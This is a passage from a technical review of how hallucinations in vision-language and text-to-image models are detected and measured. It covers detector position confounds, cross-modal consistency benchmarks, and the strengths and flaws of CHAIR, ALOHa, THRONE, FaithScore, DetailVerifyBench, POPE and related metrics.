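The position baseline came within two points of the best detector. Dividing the position by the length of the caption raised the baseline's average score to 80.5, and this adjusted baseline beat all seven detectors on both LLaVA models. Internal signals were more useful on newer VLMs, where the best detector scored 79.3 on Qwen3-VL and 80.2 on Gemma 4, compared with 74.2 and 72.7 for the adjusted baseline.

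A detector might do well only because its signal changes with an object's position in the text. To test this on LLaVA-1.5-13B, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it closer to the start, and measured how far each detector's score for the object fell. They then replaced the same sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but kept the object in about the same position. By comparing the two results, they estimated that position accounted for 98% of the fall for PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens.

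The blank image was another check, because a detector that depends on the image should stop working when there is nothing to see. Internal Confidence and the two probability detectors fell to chance or below, but SVAR and PAS hardly changed. When the model was asked to describe small things first, SVAR and PAS did little better than guessing. A product that reads labels aloud or answers short questions won't mention objects in the usual order, so good results on ordinary captions are a poor guide to how well these two detectors would work in such a product.

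The weaker detectors can still help because they pick up different errors. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone had an AUROC of 83, and combining it with all seven detectors raised this to 89.

Zohrabi and colleagues designed their own detector, also called HaloProbe, to use position without letting it drown out everything else. One part estimates g, the probability that an object is real, from only its position and how often the caption repeats it. Another part estimates f from attention in each layer and the model's confidence. They trained it on data with equal numbers of real and invented objects at each position and repetition count, so it couldn't use these as a shortcut. The detector then combines the two estimates:

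P(real) = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

For example, if an object has a 60% chance of being real based on the position but a 30% chance based on the internal signals, the combined estimate is about 39%.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe reached an AUROC of 93.5, compared with 90.2 for the best earlier result, which came from a different random sample of photographs. Its accuracy was 90%, but calling every object real would give more than 84%. Zohrabi and colleagues also used the detector to choose or edit captions, which reduced the share containing an invented object from about 52% to 19%. That share rose to 36% when they left out position and repetition, but only to 22% when they left out the detailed attention signals, so even this stronger detector depends heavily on surface features of the text.

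### Are there comparable detectors for image generators?

The 2025 survey by Chen, Min and colleagues found almost no detectors for text-to-image hallucination. One likely reason is that captions are easier to divide into parts that a detector can score. In a caption, the word "bench" has its own probability, attention and hidden state. If an image generator leaves out a cat, the image has no cat token to score. An action such as carrying a chair is also hard to score because it is spread over many parts of the picture.

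Aithal and colleagues found that when a diffusion model was producing an impossible sample, its prediction of the finished image varied unusually strongly over the last denoising steps. By discarding samples with high variation, they removed more than 95% of the hallucinations and kept 96% of the valid samples. They used artificial data, though, and the method tests whether a sample resembles the training data, not whether it matches a prompt, so a well-drawn dog would pass even if the user had asked for a cat.

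Qiao and colleagues use a generator's confidence, but to improve its training. They give Infinity a correct picture and measure the average probability c that it assigns to the right value of each token's bits. The token then receives the weight

m = (0.7 − c) / (0.7 − 0.3), limited to the range from 0 to 1

so training concentrates on the tokens that the model finds hard. This confidence can't serve as a detector, because the calculation needs the correct picture, which nobody has when a user asks for a new one. It also made only a modest difference to training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised the smallest Infinity model's overall score from 50.8 to 57.3, and the weights raised it further to 58.1. For the largest model, the scores were 65.8, 66.4 and 67.5. Qiao and colleagues themselves treat low confidence as a rough guide to where errors are likely, and don't assume that it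 identifies a hallucinated token.

### Does a model that reads and draws know the same things in both directions?

Unified multimodal models both read and generate images, so researchers can test whether the two kinds of error have a common cause. If a model uses the same knowledge for both tasks, it should tend to get the same facts wrong in both.

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. For example, a question about the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* asks for his name in one version and his portrait in the other. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its marks matched people's on 92% of a sample of 200.

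*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) started from images with matching captions. The tested model first answered questions about details of each image, such as the number, colour and position of objects. It then drew a picture from the caption, and a judge model answered the same questions about that picture. The tested model received credit for agreement only if both its own answer and the judge's were right.

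If a model's success in words were independent of its success in pictures, its rate of getting both right would be about the product of its two accuracies. The last column of the table gives this product.

| Model and test | Right in words | Right in pictures | Right in both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, world knowledge in GapEval | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| OmniGen2, Unison | 92.3% | 79.0% | 74.5% | 72.9% |
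| BAGEL, Unison | 96.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Unison | 98.3% | 88.1% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Unison | 98.6% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 85.1% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so a right answer in words barely helps predict whether the picture will be right. BAGEL on world knowledge is the most informative row, because the share with both right could have ranged from 46.7% to 58.5%. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made so few reading errors that almost no overlap with their picture errors was possible. They are the newest models in these tests, but both companies have since released newer ones.

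The results on GapEval's reasoning questions are less clear. GPT-Image-1 got both versions right on 51.0% of them, well above the 40.9% expected if the results on the two versions were unrelated. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got both right on only 12.8%, below the expected 18.7%.

Liu and colleagues found that D-DiT, which uses diffusion for both tasks, had a higher agreement score than TokenFlow, which separates them (58.1% and 44.5%). The same calculation, multiplying each model's accuracies on the two tasks, gives 56.2% and 43.8%, so nearly all of the difference comes from D-DiT drawing more accurately. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the unified design may be the reason.

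XTC-Bench compares the two directions on more than 31,000 individual facts, such as the colour of a car. A judge model gives the drawing a score g and the answer about the original photograph a score u, both from 0 to 1. Agreement on the fact is 1 − |g − u|. The best average was 0.706, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If every score were either right or wrong, unrelated results with that model's accuracies would agree about 64% of the time, so Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.18. The two directions are weakly related, and partly correct answers may account for some of that relation.

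A model can also agree with itself on a fact by getting it wrong in both directions. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, which multiplies the agreement on each fact by the average of g and u. This lowers the score only to 0.623 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but from 0.630 to 0.144 for the open model MMaDA, because MMaDA failed at many facts in both directions.

XTC-Bench and Unison both ask reading questions about an existing image, while their drawing tasks start from a text. This limits the comparison because similar errors may have different causes. A model may overlook a small car in a photograph and also fail to draw one on request, but the first error could come from the vision encoder and the second from a crowded prompt. Commercial products may also use separate models for the two tasks. The GPT entry in XTC-Bench, for example, combines GPT-5 with GPT-Image-1.5, and Wang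 and colleagues left it out of the agreement scores.

The editing experiment with GapEval is better evidence about shared knowledge, because Wang and colleagues changed what the models had learned. They used about 100 facts and kept a fifth of them for testing. Some training examples swapped one object for another, such as a rice cooker for a microwave oven. After training on the reading task alone, BAGEL had a text score of 0.62 and OmniGen2 had 0.56, but their drawings hardly changed. Show-o, trained on drawing alone, scored 0.89 on drawing and changed little in reading. When the researchers taught the models facts the models had previously got wrong, some knowledge transferred, but not much.

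This result isn't very surprising for BAGEL. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having separate copies of its parameters for reading and drawing, connected through attention, so training one copy need not change the other. But Show-o uses a single transformer for both tasks, and the edits still mostly affected only one of them. The test set was small, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

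Jiang and colleagues report a much larger gap on their own benchmark, VGUBench, but it is harder to interpret. They took 2,164 questions from nine text benchmarks and had models answer each one twice, once in text and once in words drawn in an image. The unified model UniLIP scored 84.07 out of 100 for correctness in text and 0.27 in images. They attribute the drop to poor alignment between reasoning and drawing, not to an inability to draw words.

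Their control task doesn't support this well. The models were given the correct answer and only had to draw it, yet UniLIP scored 3.97 and the best unified model, BAGEL, scored 11.31. If a model can't draw an answer it has been given, its picture can't show whether it could have found the answer itself. Jiang and colleagues also point out that scores on the two drawing tasks are almost uncorrelated, but near-zero scores on both would produce the same result. The clearest evidence for their view comes from Qwen-Image, which they tested as an image generator, not as a unified model. It scored 48.43 when it only had to copy the answer and 6.52 when it had to find the answer first.

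Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, asked for simple objects so that models didn't have to draw words. One prompt asked for as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. Others made up a code, such as A for 1 and 1 for a cat, and asked for the animal that A stands for. The correct number of objects was always below seven, so the difficulty wasn't in drawing large groups. The model BAGEL averaged 0.03 when it drew immediately and 0.51 when it first wrote out its reasoning. It could often work out the answer, but it used that answer in drawing only after putting it into words.

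Niu and colleagues taught models new facts about fictional characters through text alone. The models mostly failed to use these facts in pictures unless they first wrote them down. Many drawing errors therefore occur because the model doesn't apply to the picture what it can put in writing, a problem that doesn't arise in captioning.

Niu and colleagues then tried to remove the need for written reasoning. They let BAGEL reason in text, kept the pictures it judged correct, and trained it on those pictures without the reasoning. Its score for drawing the result of a one-step calculation rose from 0.07 to 0.29, still far below the 0.60 it achieved when it reasoned in text first. For the harder codes, training directly on difficult examples failed because the model learned to draw the same one of the two possible objects every time, which was right half the time by chance. The model improved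 only when training began with easy codes and moved to harder ones in stages.

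## How are invented details found in a free description of an image?

A VLM that describes a photograph freely can mention anything, so a verifier has to find the claims in the text before checking them. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, simplifies the problem by looking only for words that name one of the 80 MS-COCO object categories. Researchers still used it in late 2026, and most later methods try to fix one of its weaknesses.

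### How CHAIR counts invented objects

CHAIR processes each caption in four steps:

1. It splits the caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms and replaces it with an MS-COCO category, so "player" becomes "person". Words that aren't on the list drop out. Compound names get special treatment, so that a "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.
3. It lists the objects that are really in the image, using both the MS-COCO labels and the objects named in the human captions.
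4. It marks any object in the caption that isn't on this second list as invented.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that checking descriptions against only the labels or only the human captions made the measured hallucination rate too high, partly because people leave many visible objects out of their captions.

CHAIR then gives two rates, one per object and one per caption:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

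CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose a model writes three captions that mention 4, 5 and 6 objects, of which 1, 0 and 2 are absent from the image. CHAIRᵢ is (1 + 0 + 2) / (4 + 5 + 6) = 3/15, or 20%. CHAIRₛ is 2/3, or 67%, because two of the three captions contain an invented object.

The per-caption rate depends heavily on how much a model writes. If each mentioned object has a probability p of being invented, independently of the others, the probability that a caption with n objects contains at least one invented object is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, this is 14% for three objects and 40% for ten.

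Before CHAIR, researchers mostly scored captions by their similarity to human ones, using measures such as CIDEr. These measures can give a caption with an invented object a higher score than a correct one. The caption that put the woman with the phone on a bench had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption without the bench had 0.54. Training a captioner called TopDown to maximise CIDEr raised its score by 9%, but the share of its captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

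Rohrbach and colleagues also had people rate captions from five models for 500 images. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with these ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. This small gain suggests that invented objects are only part of what people dislike in a caption.

### What about objects outside the list of 80?

CHAIR can't detect an invented object that its list doesn't cover. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a caption with an invented nun and invented bread, in which CHAIR found no errors.

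OpenCHAIR, which Ben-Kish and colleagues published in 2024, has no fixed list of objects. As *AdaIAT* (2026) describes it, the method extracts all the objects from a caption, and a language model judges whether each is real, hallucinated or uncertain. The score is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the total number of hallucinated and real ones. Leaving out the uncertain objects can matter a good deal. If a caption has six real objects, two hallucinated and two uncertain, the score is 2/8, or 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 20%, if both uncertain objects are real, to 40%, if both are hallucinated.

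ALOHa looks for invented objects by comparing meanings. A language model extracts the visible objects from the caption and from human captions of the same image, and an object detector adds what it finds in the image to the list from the human captions. A second model scores the similarity of each object phrase in the caption to each phrase on that reference list, normally from 0 to 1. An algorithm then pairs phrases from the two lists to maximize total similarity. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, so if the image shows a dog, "wolf" scores higher than "potato". The caption's score is the lowest of its objects' scores, so correct objects can't make up for an invented one.

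ALOHa doesn't penalise a caption for being general. "Shirt" is acceptable if the human captions mention a white shirt, but "purple shirt" isn't. If a caption says "a fork or knife", only one of them needs to be present, and ALOHa ignores objects that the caption says might be present.

Petryk and colleagues tested how often each method could point to the wrong object in a caption known to contain an error.

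| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT: captions in which experts labelled the errors | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| FOIL: MS-COCO captions with one object swapped for a similar one | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL: the same kind of swap, with objects beyond MS-COCO | 14.4% | 45.2% |

CHAIR did better on FOIL because the swapped words all come from the categories on its list. On HAT, the most realistic test, ALOHa found a wrong object in only about one caption in five. Some of HAT's errors are wrong verbs or relations, which neither method is designed to find. ALOHa can also miss an invented object if it is similar to one in the human captions. It gave a high score to an invented electric guitar because the human captions mentioned an acoustic one.

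### When does a caption claim that an object is there?

Matching words can also produce false alarms. CHAIR counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair. If a description of a fruit shop says the display is appealing for customers, CHAIR counts "customers" as an invented person.

*THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses language models instead of the word list to find invented objects. VLMs first described 5,000 MS-COCO photographs. Three small language models then read each description, without seeing the image, and answered whether it implied the presence of each of the 80 objects. Each language model answered three versions of the question, which gave nine votes per object. THRONE ignores an object unless all nine votes agree. When people checked a sample, they confirmed 96% of the hallucinations that THRONE reported, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

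The captions in that test came from VLMs of 2023 and early 2024. In October 2026, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, showed that both methods make a more basic mistake, and that it matters more for newer models. A caption can name an object without claiming that it's in the picture. "A bench for people to sit on" doesn't say that anyone is there. Hsu and colleagues call such mentions non-assertive and distinguish four types:

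- purpose, as in the bench for people;
- depictive, as in "a painting of a ship";
- negation, as in "no cars are visible";
- hedged, as in "possibly a remote control".

NAME-Bench contains 25,497 object mentions from captions by five open VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. Each model described MS-COCO photographs in at most 128 tokens. GPT-4o read the captions without the images and labelled whether each mention asserted that the object was present. The MS-COCO labels showed whether the object was really there. A mention counts as a hallucination only if it asserts the presence of an object that is absent.

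Two people relabelled 250 of the mentions. They agreed with each other on 91.8% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.79) and with GPT-4o on an average of 90.9%.

Hsu and colleagues first measured how common non-assertive mentions are in captions of 2,000 random images per model. These made up 1.3% of the object mentions from LLaVA-1.5 and 4.2% to 5.0% of those from the four newer models. Real hallucinations were much less common in the newer models, at 5.7% to 8.9% of asserted objects, compared with 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5. The researchers then collected more non-assertive mentions and tested how often CHAIR and THRONE counted them as hallucinations. For this comparison, they used a majority vote in THRONE because its nine votes often disagreed about such mentions. The table gives the range over the five VLMs.

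| Type of mention | Counted by CHAIR | Counted by THRONE |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depictive | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | 30–68% | 0–14% |

CHAIR doesn't distinguish non-assertive mentions, which name an object without claiming that it is really there, from ordinary claims. The ones it doesn't count as hallucinations mostly name objects that happen to be in the picture. THRONE handles "no cars" correctly, but it often treats a painted ship as a real one. Even with a larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, THRONE counted 41% of the newer models' non-assertive mentions as hallucinations.

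The effect on a newer model's score is large because the model makes few real errors. Of 1,000 objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentions, about 50 are non-assertive, meaning the model doesn't claim they are in the image, and CHAIR counts about 25 of these as hallucinations. The other 950 include about 63 real hallucinations, and CHAIR detects 43 of them. More than a third of the 68 errors it reports are therefore false alarms. Hsu and colleagues put the share of false alarms at 28% to 37% for the four newer models, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. A developer could improve a model's CHAIR score just by training it to say "no cars are visible" less often.

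These figures depend on the MS-COCO labels being complete. CHAIR found only 64% to 92% of the hallucinations in NAME-Bench because it also accepts objects that appear in human captions. Some of the objects counted as missed hallucinations may be in the images but not in the labels, in which case the newer models hallucinate even less than the benchmark indicates.

Detectors that use a VLM's internal signals have the same problem. Hsu and colleagues tested twelve, setting each one's threshold to flag 10% of the objects that were both asserted and present. Every detector flagged a larger share of the non-assertive mentions, from 14% to 80% depending on the detector and VLM. SVAR, which measures attention to the image, flagged at least 97% of negations, presumably because when a VLM writes "no cars", the picture has no cars for it to attend to.

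Some detectors can learn from examples to tell non-assertive mentions from hallucinations. On LLaVA-1.5, about 100 non-assertive mentions in the training data reduced the false-alarm rates of five trained detectors from 18–52% to 4–6%. On the newer models, reaching 5–10% took five to ten times as much data, and the detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations. For example, the share that Lookback Lens caught on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 64% to 51%. When the newer models read LLaVA-1.5's captions instead of their own, the gap between them and LLaVA-1.5 shrank substantially, so the wording of the captions seems to be part of the cause.

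A text filter applied before detection removed 62% to 69% of non-assertive mentions. It also removed 2% to 4% of the newer models' real hallucinations, compared with 0.2% of LLaVA-1.5's.

Hedged mentions are the most debatable type. "Possibly a bird" could count as a weak claim, and on the newer models one detector flagged hedges much more often when the object was absent (73–83%) than when it was present (43–47%). These flags may be useful to a reader, even though NAME-Bench counts them as false alarms. Never penalising hedges would also let a model avoid penalties by adding "possibly" to everything it wasn't sure of. When Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with hedges treated as claims, the five detectors without special training still flagged 29% to 58% of the remaining non-assertive mentions on the newer models, so the main result doesn't depend on how hedges are counted.

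### How can a verifier check colours, counts and positions?

The methods so far mainly check for objects. A caption that gives a car the wrong colour, or puts a man in front of it when he is behind it, can still get a perfect CHAIR score. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) also checks these details, without needing labels or human captions.

FaithScore first splits an answer at its punctuation marks and uses ChatGPT to separate descriptions of the image from analysis, such as a guess about why someone is smiling. ChatGPT then breaks the descriptions into atomic facts, such as an object's existence, a colour, a count or a relation. A vision-language model checks whether the image supports each fact. If all facts have equal weight, the score is the share that the image supports, which is the answer's precision.

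In a second version, the score is the share of descriptive sub-sentences without any unsupported fact.

Jing and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. ChatGPT classified 90.7% of 1,382 sub-sentences correctly. The models they tried as verifiers were correct on 67% to 85% of the facts, and LLaVA-1.5 was the best. Even 85% accuracy makes it harder to distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the verifier is 85% accurate on both true and false facts, an answer with 90% true facts has an expected score of 0.78 and one with 80% true facts has 0.71, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to seven.

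### Can current models locate the errors in a long caption?

By 2026, a detailed caption could run to hundreds of words, and an editor can't tell from a single score which of them to correct. In April 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues released *DetailVerifyBench*, which tests whether VLMs can find the exact words that are wrong. Its 1,000 images are divided equally among screenshots, natural photographs, charts, film frames and posters.

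Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, which average just over 200 words. Annotators corrected the factual errors but kept the rest of the wording, so comparing the two versions shows which words were wrong. The annotation company received 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 yuan for one without. The higher rate was meant to reward careful checking, but it may also have encouraged the annotators to find fault.

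The captions contained 1,724 errors, which affected 26% of the captions for natural photographs, 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. Wang and colleagues selected images that were likely to cause errors, so these rates aren't typical. But the differences suggest that a benchmark of everyday photographs, such as MS-COCO, may cover the easiest kind of image for a current model.

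The researchers also made a second version with artificial errors by having Gemini 3 Flash change details in the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 then checked for the changes without seeing the image. The researchers removed any error it found, since that error was detectable from the text alone, and had Gemini 3 Flash try again. They repeated this twice.

The tested VLMs received the image and the caption, and had to copy the caption exactly, with markers around the wrong words. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for the tokens they marked.

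| Model | Real errors | Artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The best model found only 16% of the wrong tokens in the real captions, and only 15% of the tokens it marked were wrong. The models tested were among the strongest available in spring 2026, though newer ones may do better. The scoring is strict, because a model loses precision if it marks a whole phrase when only one word is wrong. Some low scores may also be due more to trouble copying the caption in the required format than to trouble seeing the image. That could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so much worse than similar models on the artificial errors.

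Most models were much better at finding artificial errors than real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because an artificial error is a small change to a correct text, while a real error is closely tied to how the caption was written. Real errors can also be ones that other VLMs would make. In one example, the caption mentions a Safari icon in a Mac's dock. The icon is normally there but was missing from the image, and most of the models didn't notice. The models ranked similarly on the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for F1, so artificial errors are useful for comparing models but greatly overstate how well a model would check a real caption.

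Errors in reading text were the easiest to find, and Gemini 3 Pro located 40% of the wrong tokens of this type. Errors about spatial relations were the most common, and most models found less than 15% of them. FaithScore's verifier has an easier task because it checks one fact at a time, but a verifier that can't identify where things are will make the same mistakes about spatial relations.

### Why do short and vague captions score well?

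A caption with little detail contains few errors. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could answer "A natural scene" for every image but one, correctly name a single object in the remaining image, and get a perfect CHAIR score, because the only object it mentioned was in the image.

Coverage measures counter this by also counting what a caption leaves out. Suppose each of the three images in the earlier example contains eight of the listed objects. The captions correctly name 12 of the 24, so their recall is 50%. With a precision of 80%, their F1 is 0.62. A model that names only the most obvious object in each image would have a CHAIRᵢ of 0, but a recall of only 12.5% and an F1 of 0.22.

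THRONE reports precision, recall and F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. Half of LRV-Instruction's descriptions were shorter than about 103 characters, and it had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 56.7%. InstructBLIP wrote about five times as much, with a precision of 70.8% and a recall of 74.3%. InstructBLIP scored higher on F1, by 72.5 to 67.0, but LRV-Instruction scored higher on F0.5, by 75.3 to 71.5. The right weighting depends on whether a missing object or an invented one does more harm to the reader.

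AMBER, a 2023 benchmark, includes a score called Cover, which measures how many of the annotated objects a description mentions. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From Suppression to Repair*, used AMBER to test ResOT, a method that adjusts a VLM's hidden states as it generates text. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.4% to 25.1%, while Cover fell only from 48.7% to 48.2%. This is good evidence that ResOT did more than make the model mention fewer objects.

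Their evidence from MS-COCO is weaker. CHAIRₛ fell from 51.4% to 29.2%, and they argue that caption quality improved because BLEU-1 rose from 0.17 to 0.23. But BLEU-1 mainly measures the share of a caption's words that also appear in human captions, which are usually one sentence long in MS-COCO, so shortening a long description can raise its score. GPT-4o's rating of the detail in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions fell slightly, from 6.09 to 5.81 out of 10.

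Object recall also doesn't count details about the objects. If a caption adds the colour of a car, the text on a sign and the position of every person, its recall stays the same, although each added detail could be wrong. Measuring coverage more fully requires a list of the details that a good description should include, which takes much more work to make than a list of objects.

### What do researchers compare in 2026?

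The usual test is still close to the one in *OPERA* (2023), a paper on reducing hallucinations. Other researchers reuse its selection of 500 MS-COCO images. Zhao and colleagues used these images with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail" and a limit of 512 tokens. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, used 500 random images, almost the same prompt and a limit of 140 tokens. *VIGOR* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that generate text by diffusion, reports results for lengths of 64 and 512.

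These choices can change a score more than the methods under test do. For unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with the most likely token chosen at each step, Jana and colleagues report a CHAIRₛ of 47.8%, Zhao and colleagues report 51.4%, and *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports 20.4%. A much shorter token limit could produce a gap this large. Half of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions in THRONE were longer than 509 characters, or very roughly 130 tokens. A 64-token limit would therefore cut most of them off about halfway, removing many of the objects mentioned late, which are the ones most often invented. A 140-token limit would let more than half of them finish, which may be why the first two figures are close.

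In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but their captions averaged about nine words, so length varied little.

*OPERA* swaps the formulas for CHAIRᵢ and CHAIRₛ, so readers have to check which rate a paper means.

Jana and colleagues state that a fair comparison must keep recall close to the original model's, but their results show that this criterion doesn't always determine which method is better. On Qwen-VL-Chat, their method reduced CHAIRₛ from 46.6% to 40.8% and raised recall from 75.6% to 77.4%. Another method, SPIN, reduced CHAIRₛ to 31.0% but lowered recall to 72.4%. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding invented objects might reasonably prefer SPIN.

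*Attention Reallocation* (2025) avoids this problem by adjusting its method until its F1 matches the best competitor's and then comparing CHAIR scores. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) instead combines object precision and recall in one score, which requires choosing a weight for each.

CHAIRₛ scores from a sample of 500 images are also imprecise. If half the captions contain an invented object, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.4 points. Testing two methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but an improvement of one or two points is still weak evidence of a real difference.

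The choice of VLM may now matter as much as the number of images. Jana and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and *Beyond Global Editing* all report CHAIR only for VLMs from 2023, such as LLaVA-1.5. Almost everything CHAIR counts as a hallucination for LLaVA-1.5 is a claim about an absent object, but about a third of what it counts for the newer models in NAME-Bench is not. For those newer models, the same fall in CHAIR could come partly from a change in wording.

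## What do yes-or-no questions about an image measure?

A yes-or-no question avoids most of the difficulty of interpreting a free description, because it names the object and a verifier only has to compare a one-word answer with a label. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, turned to such questions after finding that small changes to a prompt could greatly alter a CHAIR score. When they asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description".

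### How POPE chooses its questions

Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 MS-COCO photographs. For each one it asks six questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that aren't. POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- The random version picks any MS-COCO objects that the image's labels don't list.
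- The popular version picks the unlisted objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version picks the unlisted objects that most often appear together with the ones in the image, such as a mouse for a photograph of a laptop and keyboard.

Each version has 3,000 questions. Researchers now often add images from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, which brings the total to 27,000 questions (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025).

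If a VLM guesses based on which objects usually appear together, it should do worst on the adversarial version. The best model in the original test, InstructBLIP, had an F1 of 89.3 on the random version, 83.5 on the popular one and 78.5 on the adversarial one.

Li and colleagues also argued that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 3.2 for its CHAIR score. But with the standard wording, LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions, and its F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, close to the score for answering yes every time. Its F1 may have varied little across wordings because it gave nearly the same answer to every question.

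### How can a model score well by saying yes?

Suppose a test has 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones, and a model answers yes to 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. It has 90 true positives, 60 false positives, 10 false negatives and 40 true negatives. Its accuracy is 65% (130/200), its precision is 60% (90/150) and its recall is 90% (90/100), which gives an F1 of 72%. A model that answers yes to every question, regardless of the image, has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67%.

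F1 also penalizes a tendency to say no more than a tendency to say yes. A cautious model that says yes to 40 present objects and 10 absent ones makes the same number of mistakes as the first model, but its F1 is only 53%.

In 2023, three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested said yes to at least 95% of the questions in every version of POPE, and one of them, MultiModal-GPT, said yes practically every time. Their mediocre F1 scores of 67 to 69 therefore contain almost no information about what the models saw.

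*MME* (2023), a broader benchmark, addresses this by asking two questions about each image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. It reports ordinary accuracy and "accuracy+", the share of images for which both answers are right. Random guessing gives an accuracy+ of about 25%, and always saying yes gives 0. *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on yes questions and its accuracy on no questions. The table applies these scores to the examples above.

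| Answers | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy+ | PhD index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to 90 present and 60 absent objects | 65% | 72% | 30–40% | 55% |
| Yes to 40 present and 10 absent objects | 65% | 53% | 30–40% | 55% |
| Always yes | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Accuracy+ is a range because it depends on which right answers fall on the same image.

PhD has about 102,000 questions on objects, attributes, positions, counts and sentiment, with wrong answers chosen separately for each image. For a photograph of a black motorcycle in front of a red bus, one question is whether the motorcycle is red. The correct answer is yes for half the questions, but the ten open models in the paper answered yes 69% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 46% of the time. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen-VL scored 0.88 and 0.86 on POPE, but 0.81 and 0.49 on PhD.

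However, vision accounts for only part of the gap on PhD. In two of PhD's four modes, a misleading text comes before the question. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.44 on plain questions about everyday photographs and 0.01 when the text contradicted the image, despite an instruction to trust the image. Its overall score of 0.27 therefore reflects which input it followed as much as what it could see.

Using equal numbers of yes and no questions also has a drawback, because real images lack far more objects than they contain. Kaul and colleagues extended POPE to ask about all 80 MS-COCO objects in 5,000 images. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%, and they concluded that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. But precision would fall even if the model answered each kind of question as well as before. Suppose a model says yes to 90% of present objects and 5% of absent ones. On a balanced test,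 its precision is about 95%. If an image contains 3 of the 80 objects, the model gives on average 2.7 correct yeses and 3.9 wrong ones, for a precision of 41%. The complete version is a better guide to how many false objects a user would encounter when asking about every object, but its lower precision doesn't show that the model is worse at answering any one question.

### How much do wrong labels change the results?

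POPE takes its answers from the MS-COCO labels, so it inherits their mistakes. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people relabeled the objects in all 500 images by consensus. Of the questions POPE had labeled "yes", 9.3% were labeled wrongly and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no".

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involved a similar or related object. For example, a scooter was labeled a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard were labeled a laptop. The wrong "no" labels usually involved something small or hidden, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Under the original labels, a model that identified every object correctly would be marked wrong on about 5.5% of the questions, before counting the ambiguous ones.

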